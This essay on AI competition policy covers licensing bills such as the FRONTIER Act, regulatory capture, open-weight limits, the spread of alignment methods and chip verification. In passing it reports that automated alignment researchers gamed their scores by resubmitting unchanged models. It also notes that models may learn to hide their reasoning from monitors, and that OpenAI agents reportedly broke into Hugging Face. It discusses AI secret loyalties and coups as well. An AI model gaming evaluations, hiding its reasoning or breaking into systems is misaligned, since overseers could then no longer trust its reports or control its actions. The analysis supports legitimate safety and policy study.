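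The H200 deal was also a chance to bargain with American chips. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader shares technology and the laggard leaves the race in return. The United States asked for a tariff, testing and checks on buyers, but nothing about how Chinese developers would test or release their models.

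## Economic studies and bill texts on licensing and audits

Export controls treat OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike, and so does a safety rule that all three must follow. But the safety rule may also protect them from smaller companies that could one day overtake them, which is why licensing is marked as entrenching between companies in the opening table. Whether that mark is right depends mostly on who pays for compliance and who decides whether a developer has complied.

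### How a rule protects incumbents

Some compliance costs are about the same for companies of all sizes. If a law made every developer spend $20 million a year on tests, audits and compliance staff, that would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 20% of a $100 million one, money the smaller developer could have spent on building models. The example probably overstates the difference, since a company with ten models has more to test than a company with one.

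A law can also require an assessment that few people are qualified to carry out. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A developer with several models on sale can wait nine months, but a start-up with 18 months of cash would use up half of it.

Incumbents also help to write the standards, often because they employ the people who understand the technology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for government oversight of the most capable models, and seven of its 24 contributors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. Even when they act in good faith, people who have spent years running one company's tests will tend to treat those tests as normal, and a newcomer with a different method then has to prove that it works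 equally well.

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that one of their main aims is to control the entry of rivals. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule and can easily organise, while millions of customers each lose too little to fight it. When an industry comes to control its own regulation in this way, economists call it regulatory capture.

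The theory gives good reason to be suspicious when incumbents ask for rules. But a company may also want a rule because it wants to be more careful and would fall too far behind its competitors if it did so alone. Its support doesn't show whether the rule would entrench it.

### Websites, cement and medical devices

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the EU's General Data Protection Regulation by tracking more than 27,000 websites' use of outside vendors, such as advertising and analytics companies. A week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained relative share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but they persisted among advertising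 vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

Here the effect came from customers' choices. The same could happen in AI if customers such as banks preferred developers with an official assessment. A small developer exempt from the law would then save the cost of the assessment but have nothing to show those customers. But most of the effect on websites disappeared within months, so it is weak evidence that a rule can protect incumbents for long.

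Rules on new entrants can do more lasting harm to competition. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) studied American cement makers after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act by estimating a model of how companies decide to enter the market, expand and close plants. The amendments mainly raised the one-off cost of entry, and Ryan put the resulting loss to the market at between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Incumbents gain in his model because they face fewer new rivals, whereas a conventional estimate, which counts only compliance spending, would show them losing money.

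Cement makers sell much the same product for decades, whereas AI companies overtake one another every few months. But most of that overtaking has been among three or four companies that were already large. A barrier to entry wouldn't stop it, but would affect whether a fifth company could join them. Even then, $20 million is small compared with the billions that a fifth company would need for chips.

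Approval requirements can also slow the leading company. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that pioneers of new types of medical device spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than the companies that followed them. The novelty of the technology explained little of this delay, but approval became considerably faster once the regulator published objective guidelines. Small firms were less likely to be pioneers, perhaps because the wait was harder for them to afford.

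An AI licence that worked in this way would narrow the gaps between the leading companies, because an extra wait of 7.2 months is more than four times as long as a model typically spends at the top. The wait is also about as long as the American lead over China, so it would nearly erase that lead if Chinese developers didn't have to wait.

A law can spare small companies much of its burden by exempting them. Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimated that these laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Small firms benefited most, and some firms stayed just below 50 employees to avoid the rules. An AI developer that wants to reach the frontier can't easily stay small enough to be exempt, because it has to spend billions to get there.

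### Licences for developers and licences for assessors

Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing as one of several options. They wanted regulators to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance. To do the last, an authority could penalise developers after a violation, or the government could license the release of frontier models and perhaps their development. They warned against overregulation that would stifle innovation, but also against regulating too slowly to keep up with the technology.

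The National AI Charter Act, a framework from Democratic Rep. Pramila Jayapal, is much closer to full licensing. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and those valued at $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). A promising AI start-up can reach that valuation before it sells much, so Congress would probably decide on almost every serious new competitor. An established company with lobbyists in Washington would find it easier to get approval than a new one would.

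Yet the same framework would weaken some incumbents, because a chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. Google, which owns both, would have to split up.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, sets three tiers of developer, and each tier must meet the duties of the tiers below it as well as its own. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with other sponsors in July.

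| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |

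The dollar amounts are totals over the past 36 months and include affiliates, so Google DeepMind is counted with the rest of Google. For a developer whose spending is steady, the large tier begins at about $330 million a year and the very large tier at about $3.3 billion. If compliance cost $20 million a year, the smallest developer in the large tier would pay 6% of its AI spending, and the smallest in the very large tier would pay 0.6%. A developer with a $100 million budget would be in neither tier. These thresholds therefore remove most of the unfairness in the earlier example.

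They also leave a gap, because a developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $10 billion on a model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. If it used the model only for its own research, it also wouldn't have to publish a report on the model. Such a laboratory could well become the leader. Congress could close the gap by making either test sufficient.

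Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them. This prevents a regulator from gradually extending the law to small developers, but it could weaken the law as training requires less computing power. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed to train a given model every eight months, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ in two years. A developer could then train an equally capable model without being covered.

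### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would license assessors, which it calls independent verification organizations, not developers. Developers in the upper two tiers would have to register with the Commerce Department and pay a fee, but the U.S. House text lists no grounds for refusing a registration. If an assessor found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to explain in writing what it will do about it. A bad assessment wouldn't by itself block a release, so Amuse on X's worry about how long a developer could survive a refusal is exaggerated.

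Only the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model, by finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. Developers could challenge an order at a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify it. This power would cover developers in every tier, and a small developer could run out of money during even a short suspension.

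Some smaller provisions favour incumbents. Developers already in the top tier would have a year to hire an assessor once Commerce had licensed one with room for a client. A company that reached the tier later would have 90 days. Safety frameworks would have to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, which today's leaders have largely developed. Most fines could reach $1 million a day whatever the size of the company. Thirty days at that rate would equal 0.3% of a $10 billion budget and 30% of a $100 million one.

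Assessors could also be scarce, because they would have to be independent of the AI industry, where most people with the right skills work. The sponsors seem to have expected this, since the bill requires a yearly government report on the assessors' capacity and on barriers to entering their market. Amuse on X considers such a report useful but late. It suggests publishing waiting times and letting a developer take its evidence to a new assessor, so that switching would not mean repeating a year's work. Both changes would help, although easier switching would also let developers shop around for a lenient assessor.

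Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models instead. That would remove the risk that developers choose friendly assessors, but the reviewing agency would need the same scarce experts, and developers couldn't switch to another reviewer if it was slow.

### Where the bills stand

The House referred H.R. 9925 to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But on 19 November Trahan published the outline of a new version without him. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte's support. A new Congress begins in January, with Democrats in control of both chambers, and any bill that has not passed by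 then will lapse.

The new version would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which would bring it closer to licensing. The July version would stop states from adding their own duties on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. The new version would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

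Several states already have such laws. California's SB 53 requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety frameworks. Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits when it passed SB 315, and the audits will begin in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating the Illinois law and helped shape New York's. Their involvement fits Stigler's theory, except that these laws put their main duties on companies like them.

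The industry also disagrees about what it wants. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, prefers one national standard and argues that conflicting state rules cost smaller businesses the most. This argument is good for rules that cover everyone who sells or uses AI, but much weaker for frontier safety laws, because their main duties don't apply to small businesses.

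### The charge of a cartel

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative in October 2026, accused Anthropic's chief executive of using safety to protect his company from competition. Amodei's September essay had called for regulation of all American frontier companies, permanent outside evaluators inside them, and a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. The article argues that such rules would crush start-ups, which can't afford them. It also argues that the leading companies would slow down together and cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken.

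The article supports the second accusation with the example of American railways. The railway cartel had trouble keeping prices high because its members secretly gave customers discounts. The companies then lobbied for prices to be published, which made the cheating visible. On this view, Amodei's evaluators would make cheating on an agreement to slow down visible too.

Supporters of regulation reply that the rules would cover only the biggest companies. According to Amuse on X, Chris Lehane of OpenAI wants a federal law aimed at a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and says it should reduce the concentration of power. The thresholds in H.R. 9925 make this a strong reply to the first accusation. Amuse on X concedes that the bill would not make a tiny laboratory go before a licensing board, but thinks the shortage of assessors could still shut out growing companies.

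Thresholds also help answer the second accusation, though less well. If only the leaders had to slow down, other companies could catch up, as the laggard does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A cartel would want the rules to cover those companies too. In practice, though, few companies below the top tier have the money to catch up, so the main competition might come from China. The American Conservative also objects to Amodei's proposal to coordinate with China, because it would slow the remaining competitors.

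If the companies agree only to inspections for dangerous behaviour, they can still compete on price and quality. But an agreement on how fast to improve their models is much closer to an agreement to limit output, and the article is right to be suspicious of it. A regulator could instead set the pace by public criteria, so the companies would not need to negotiate it among themselves.

One of Amodei's proposals, the legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new model to build better ones, would be levelling because it would hurt the leader most. If the law covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, a laggard could usually continue its research at once, while the leader would have to wait longer than the seven weeks that a model typically stays in front.

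Permanent evaluators could have the opposite effect if they became too expensive. The American Conservative puts Anthropic's contract with the consulting firm Accenture at $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, Anthropic is paying $200 million a year, ten times the $20 million in the earlier example. If a regulator treated this contract as the standard, smaller companies would find it very hard to comply.

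### Limits on open weights

Restricting open-weight models would probably entrench today's leaders more than audits would, because smaller companies would lose strong models they can build on. The American Conservative suggests that open models are the real target of regulation, though it notes that Amodei's essay did not mention them. It gives no direct evidence of that motive, but closed developers would gain if their free competitors disappeared.

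The article also describes how an open model helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents broke into it. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse the attack, but Claude's safeguards blocked its questions about hacking, so it used GLM, an open Chinese model. A ban on open models would have removed that option.

The main argument for limits on open models is Shevlane's point that nobody can recall downloaded weights. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that models could spread quickly and let people get around safeguards. Kimi K3's weak safeguards make that warning more concrete. Even if defenders benefit from most open models, the harm from a single model that made a biological weapon much easier to build could outweigh those benefits.

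The FRONTIER Act would not ban open releases. It names releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that opened an existing frontier model might have to publish a new report with its risk assessments. Commerce could also order an extra assessment for the largest developers.

Emergency orders would be harder to apply to open models. An order would normally cover the original model and altered versions of it. A closed developer could comply by switching its model off, but an open developer could only stop offering downloads and could not remove the copies people already had. An order against an open model would be most useful before release, when the evidence of danger is usually weakest.

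The bill is also unclear about companies that adapt another developer's open model. It counts the computing power used for the original training run together with that used for later changes. If the original run can be another company's, a start-up that adapted a downloaded model could count as a frontier developer. The start-up would face only the lightest duties, but the fines could still be large for a company of its size.

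An American limit on publishing model weights would not stop Chinese companies from publishing theirs. American start-ups would have to build on Chinese models or pay a closed American developer. If the government also banned the use of Chinese weights, they would have to pay the closed developer. Closed American companies would gain at home, and Chinese developers could keep their users in other countries.

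A temporary delay would do less damage to competition. A law could make developers hold back open models with dangerous hacking abilities for about four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. That could still double the current four-month gap between open and closed models. A limit should therefore apply only to models that cross a specific danger threshold in tests, which would leave most open models unrestricted.

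### Design choices that favour incumbents

Several choices in these proposals matter more than whether the law uses the word "licence".

| Choice | More neutral | More entrenching |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above a high size or capability threshold | Every developer, at about the same cost |
| When the check happens | During development, or before release with a firm deadline | Before release, with no deadline |
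| Who judges | Several independent assessors who give written reasons | A few assessors, or politicians with wide discretion |
| What the standard requires | A result, by any method that works | The methods that today's leaders already use |
| Fees and fines | In proportion to size | The same amount for everyone |
| Open weights | Limits on specific dangerous abilities | A general ban |

The threshold probably matters most for competition between companies, because it determines whether a small developer pays anything. The opening table's score of "entrenches" is therefore fair for a licence that every developer needs, but too harsh for audits that cover only the biggest companies. Those audits should be roughly neutral or slightly reduce the leaders' advantage.

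The timing of the check matters more in competition between states. A licence that makes American developers wait seven months could end their lead over China, but an audit that runs alongside development should delay them little. H.R. 9925 could also cover a Chinese company that does business in the United States. If the company was large enough, it would have to open its internal records and systems to an assessor licensed by the American government, which the Chinese government would probably not allow. The company might then leave the American market and keep developing its models in China.

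## Adoption records: does alignment research reach every developer?

American audit rules bind only companies that do business in the United States, but a developer anywhere can read a published alignment method and try it the same day. The opening table lists alignment research as neutral, assuming that companies publish their methods, that the methods cost little and work on other developers' models, and that developers use them.

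### What companies publish and what they keep

Three companies near the front write most of the safety research that AI companies publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts technical papers relevant to extreme risks from 2023 to May 2026. Anthropic published 46, Google DeepMind 40 and OpenAI 28, together about nine in ten of the total. Meta published nine and Alibaba four, and the index lists none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Competitors could read these papers for free, so if publishing them affects the race at all, it helps laggards.

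A count of published papers leaves out research that companies keep private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons a company might withhold its work. If a published safety method also makes models more capable, competitors could benefit from it without becoming any safer. A company might also withhold a method that works but costs too much to use, because publishing it would presumably bring pressure to adopt it. A commenter adds that companies probably don't want to publish work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI work that people can't easily check), because it helps with capabilities too.

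There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) mentions safety researchers at Google DeepMind who find it harder to get permission to publish. It also used an AI model to sort research posts by title, and found that the share of Anthropic's posts about safety had fallen steadily. But Anthropic may just be posting more about its products, since the Future of Life Institute counted 11 Anthropic safety papers in 2024 and 20 in 2025.

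Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy too. According to the Chinese science-news article *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), drug companies can patent what they publish, but AI companies usually gain little from disclosing an advance. In 2017, for example, Google published the design behind today's language models, and nobody paid it for the idea. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of 317 AI companies valued at over $1 billion have never led a published paper. The study behind both articles overstates this secrecy because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where Anthropic publishes much of its safety work.

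### From a simulated backflip to Chinese chatbots

Nearly every major developer has adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. RLHF can teach behaviour that people recognise but can't easily write rules for, such as declining a dangerous request politely.

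In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose between short video clips. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to specify. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3. Its testers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-weight model. Anthropic, Google and Meta also used the method. Alibaba reported using it for its Qwen chat models about a year and a half after OpenAI's GPT-3 results. DeepSeek trained early chat models with direct preference optimisation, a simpler version from Stanford that learns from the comparisons without a reward model. Researchers at Peking University extended the method by scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

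So a safety method spread from American companies to Chinese ones without a treaty or a law, but it spread because it made products better. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses it as an example of safety work that also improves performance. Its spread is therefore weak evidence that developers will adopt safety methods that make their products slower or less popular.

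A developer can also adopt RLHF without adopting its original purpose, because the model learns whatever the developer asks people to reward. That may be careful refusals or only helpfulness, so widespread use of RLHF is compatible with safeguards as weak as Kimi K3's.

### Anthropic's fixes on other companies' models

Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers is a more recent test of whether a method found inside one company can work elsewhere. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small open models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards).

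For each failure, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitor, also based on Claude, checked the code and blocked methods that used the test questions or copied a stronger model's answers. The copy then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again.

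According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, they also improved results on a test that Claude had never seen, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers because they couldn't revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

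In a further experiment, 12 automated researchers spent a week on a GLM model from Z.ai and another 12 spent a week on a larger Qwen model from Alibaba. Both groups reduced all ten failures at once. This is good evidence that the approach works on Chinese models, though the larger model has only 72 billion weights and Kimi K3 has almost 40 times as many.

Anthropic has published the code. A Chinese developer would have to run it with a model other than Claude, since Anthropic turns away firms under Chinese control. That may not be much of an obstacle, because the best Chinese models can already do many of the same coding tasks. The finished methods also don't depend on Claude, and about three-quarters of them trained the model partly on its own output. A rival could therefore easily adopt the fixes, but this isn't evidence that any rival has adopted them.

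The method works best on failures that people already know how to measure. Even then, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly researchers resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that when no test can score the research, automated researchers could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. If every developer relied on the same flawed method, they would all make the same mistake, whoever was leading.

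### What the fixes cost

Five automated researchers ran the search for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each, so it cost at most $960, plus the chips for training. A developer far behind the leader could afford that.

The safety tax also includes any ability the model loses. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model measurably worse at college-level knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The methods they kept could still have caused small, undetected losses in those skills. They also didn't test coding, which many customers pay for.

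Anthropic then tried the approach on one of its own products. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data that would fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model.

| Model | Training data | Share of safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.8, after Sonnet 5's fixes | About 2,400 examples | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 as released | Anthropic's full alignment training | 72% |

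By contrast, the published recipe for the open model Tülu 3 uses roughly 300,000 comparisons between answers, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million. Anthropic calls the small set roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure. That figure overstates the gain, because the small set only had to fix the ten failures the researchers measured, whereas the full procedure has to deal with many others.

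Based on these figures, fixing a known failure seems to be a small burden for a developer. Waiting until a dangerous model is safe to release can be a much larger one, as it was for Anthropic during its four months with Mythos. A lagging developer might willingly copy the fixes but skip the wait.

### Which developers use them

Outsiders can rarely see which methods a company uses. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents for only four of 30 leading AI agents. The Future of Life Institute's grades are the best available comparison across companies. A panel of outside experts scores each company's safety practices from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A). The table shows the 2026 scores beside those from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

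| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in 2025) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

If good practice were spreading quickly, the lowest-scoring companies should have been catching up. DeepSeek was 2.27 points behind Anthropic in 2025 and 2.19 points behind a year later, a change that means little because the institute also changed some of its indicators. Two Chinese companies scored higher than the American xAI and the French Mistral, so the divide is not simply between countries. No company scored above a D+ in the existential safety part of the index, which includes technical research.

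The grades also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military contracts, so they are only indirect evidence about alignment methods. In the institute's survey, which allows one closer comparison, OpenAI and Z.ai both said that developers should be cautious about punishing a model for bad reasoning during training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of deception, but a model punished for bad reasoning may learn to hide it.

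OpenAI also reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models, had corrected the training, and had seen no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. It uses another model to read the reasoning of its internal coding agents. Z.ai said that it logs its internal use of models and analyses the logs for abnormal activity, but it has not published a plan that outsiders could examine. The idea of monitoring models has clearly reached this Chinese developer, but it is harder to know how fully Z.ai practises it.

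Companies also copy one another when they weaken safety commitments, or at least make similar changes. Google DeepMind committed in its first safety framework to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. In the second it said that it might pause, and the current framework contains no such commitment. Meta replaced a rule to stop at its highest danger level with one to continue with mitigations. Anthropic weakened its own promise in the same period. A promise to stop probably needs a law or an agreement behind it, whereas a method that costs $960 can spread without one.

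### What rivals can safely share

Governments may worry about helping a rival even when the research is about safety. Bucknall and colleagues set out four risks of cooperating:

- The work could make the most advanced AI systems more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could reveal secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

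They then judged four areas of technical work against these risks.

| Area | What makes it safer or riskier to share | A danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | It mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made | A rival could build in a hidden way to cheat |
| Shared protocols | They put into writing what both sides already know | Countries may bend standards to suit themselves |
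| Infrastructure | Computers and software for safety research can serve other research | A rival could misuse or tamper with them |
| Evaluations | Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it | Tests of hacking or weapons skills can expose secrets |

Verification and protocols came out best largely because each side can limit in advance what it reveals. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others observe their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Protocols need even less access, since two countries can agree on what counts as an AI incident without giving each other access to any models. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against cooperating on the other two. Testing whether models give false or biased answers, for instance, reveals little sensitive information.

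These are experts' judgements rather than measurements, and the four areas don't include methods for training models to behave well. Those methods would probably do worse on the first two risks, given how much RLHF improved products. A leading state might still want to share such methods. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks gave Soviet leaders more reliable control over their weapons, and the Americans judged that this made the United States safer too.

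### When the system obeys too well

Obedience could make AI more useful for running a country, whereas a lock on a nuclear weapon doesn't make the weapon more useful for that. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and police who might refuse an order. If AI systems replaced these people and always obeyed, whoever controlled the systems could do much more without anyone else's consent. Some people therefore see alignment research as a trap, because each advance in control makes AI more useful to someone who wants to seize power and more attractive to investors, so it arrives sooner.

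If this is right, alignment research raises the value of leading even when every developer can use it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that would raise enmity, because losing to a rival with a perfectly obedient workforce is worse than losing to a rival without one. A leader with a small lead would then take fewer precautions.

One proposed response, keeping alignment research private, would mean that only the company that made a discovery could use it. This would entrench that company without making it any less powerful.

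A better reply to the objection is that misaligned systems are dangerous under every leader. If nobody can control a very capable AI, power goes to the AI rather than to the public.

An invented example shows how strong the objection would have to be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader loses control of its AI, and a 10% chance that it uses the AI to seize power if it keeps control. The chance of either outcome is 28%. If a new alignment method cuts the chance of losing control to 5% and nothing else changes, the total falls to 14.5%. If both outcomes are equally bad, the method would make things worse overall only by raising the chance of a power grab by a leader in control from 10% to more than 24%. That could happen, since a leader who doesn't trust its AI may not dare to use it to seize power. But that would be a large increase for any single method to cause, and it is least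 likely for one that only fixes sycophancy or jailbreaks.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a power grab might work. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that have singular loyalty, meaning they obey one person or a small group. For example, an army might train robots to follow both the law and the head of state without deciding which comes first, and the robots might then carry out an illegal order. AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive could order obedient systems to build hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on until the military deployed a compromised model.

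The third route is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. This may be closer than it sounds. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) relays an Axios report from November that people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. They were worried about safety, but the decision would still limit access to a few people.

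Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that coups are a risk whether or not alignment succeeds. A leader might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal, and later lose power to them, so holding back alignment research wouldn't reliably prevent one. A coup that relies on exclusive access to advanced AI also depends more on the size of a developer's lead than on whether its systems obey, so measures that widen the lead could make such a coup easier.

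### Research that limits the leader too

Some of the safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose would restrain whoever is ahead. Developers could train models to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. Governments could buy military AI from several providers and make sure nobody controls enough of it to stage a coup. The rules for models are hard to write because laws are often ambiguous. A model that refuses too much also becomes less useful, which gives a leader an excuse to remove the rule.

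An alignment audit checks whether a model has hidden objectives. Auditors would need access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally the code and records of how the company built it. The audit could find a goal that an executive planted or that the model picked up by accident, so it helps against both dangers in the invented example. Developers can also save a digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places, so that anyone who later checks the model against it would notice tampering.

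Audits work only if the auditors are independent and know enough. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared for their trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but an auditor who needs a company's permission to publish is a poor check on its chief executive. If the leading developer were very far ahead, outside auditors also might not understand its newest techniques for hiding a loyalty. Publishing research on how to detect hidden objectives helps auditors catch up, although a plotter can read it too.

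Forethought points out that even powerful people have a reason to accept such limits while they don't know who will be in a position to stage a coup. That reason weakens once one of them is clearly ahead.

### The kinds closest to neutral

Research on detecting hidden objectives is probably the closest to leader-neutral. Any developer can use it on its own models, and outsiders can use it to check the leader. Because it does little to improve a product, companies have less reason to keep it secret, but also less reason to adopt it. The laggards that most need it may not adopt it unless a customer or regulator insists.

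Easy fixes for specific failures can make a model safer without giving its owner much new power. For example, a model that resists jailbreaks is harder for strangers to misuse. Anthropic's results suggest that such fixes work on models from several companies in two countries, so other developers could use them if someone publishes them.

Methods that make AI follow complex instructions more reliably, including scalable oversight and much of RLHF, are the least neutral. They make AI more useful to whoever controls it, and companies have the strongest commercial reasons to keep them private. They may still be worth developing, because an uncontrollable system is worse than an obedient one under most leaders.

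## Engineering and treaty studies of verification

A laggard can copy the leader's published safety methods without trusting the leader, but neither can safely slow down without trusting the other. The leader may lose its place if it pauses while the laggard carries on in secret, and the laggard falls further behind if it accepts a limit that the leader ignores. Verification looks neutral because reliable checks would protect each of them against cheating by the other.

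### What inspectors need to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks: to confirm that a developer used its chips as declared, and to confirm that there was no undeclared use in known or hidden data centres. It considers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which covers frontier training but excludes small users.

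Inspectors need to know where the chips are, what they run and how large a training run is. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and how long they ran, can estimate the maximum size of any training run there without seeing the code. For example, 10,000 H100s running at a typical 40% of their top speed perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so they would need roughly ten months to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act begins to apply.

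### Locating a chip by how fast it answers

To check a chip's location, a server in a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds can't be more than 200 km away. Several servers in different places narrow down the area.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective, fairly cheap and not intrusive, and think it could be in use in about a year. The method provides little information about chips still on a ship or in a warehouse.

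*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a prototype that used 167 public servers to place an older Nvidia chip within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It placed a newer chip within 44 km. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen. The test covered very few chips, and their hosts were cooperating.

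The main weakness is that a computer at the approved site could respond in place of a chip somewhere else, for example after someone has extracted the chip's key. The prototype guards against this with a fingerprint based on tiny speed differences between the parts of each chip, which another computer can't reproduce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that better physical protection for the key would also help. It also proposes that a device measure its own location and reveal only that it is inside a permitted area, which a state might accept more readily than constant tracking.

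### Re-running part of a training run

To make a training run checkable, a developer keeps the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the computation on machines that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy.

Inspectors don't have to repeat much of the computation. If a developer falsified 1% of the intervals, inspectors who re-ran 300 random ones would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one false one. For a run with 100,000 intervals, re-running 300 would repeat 0.3% of the original computation.

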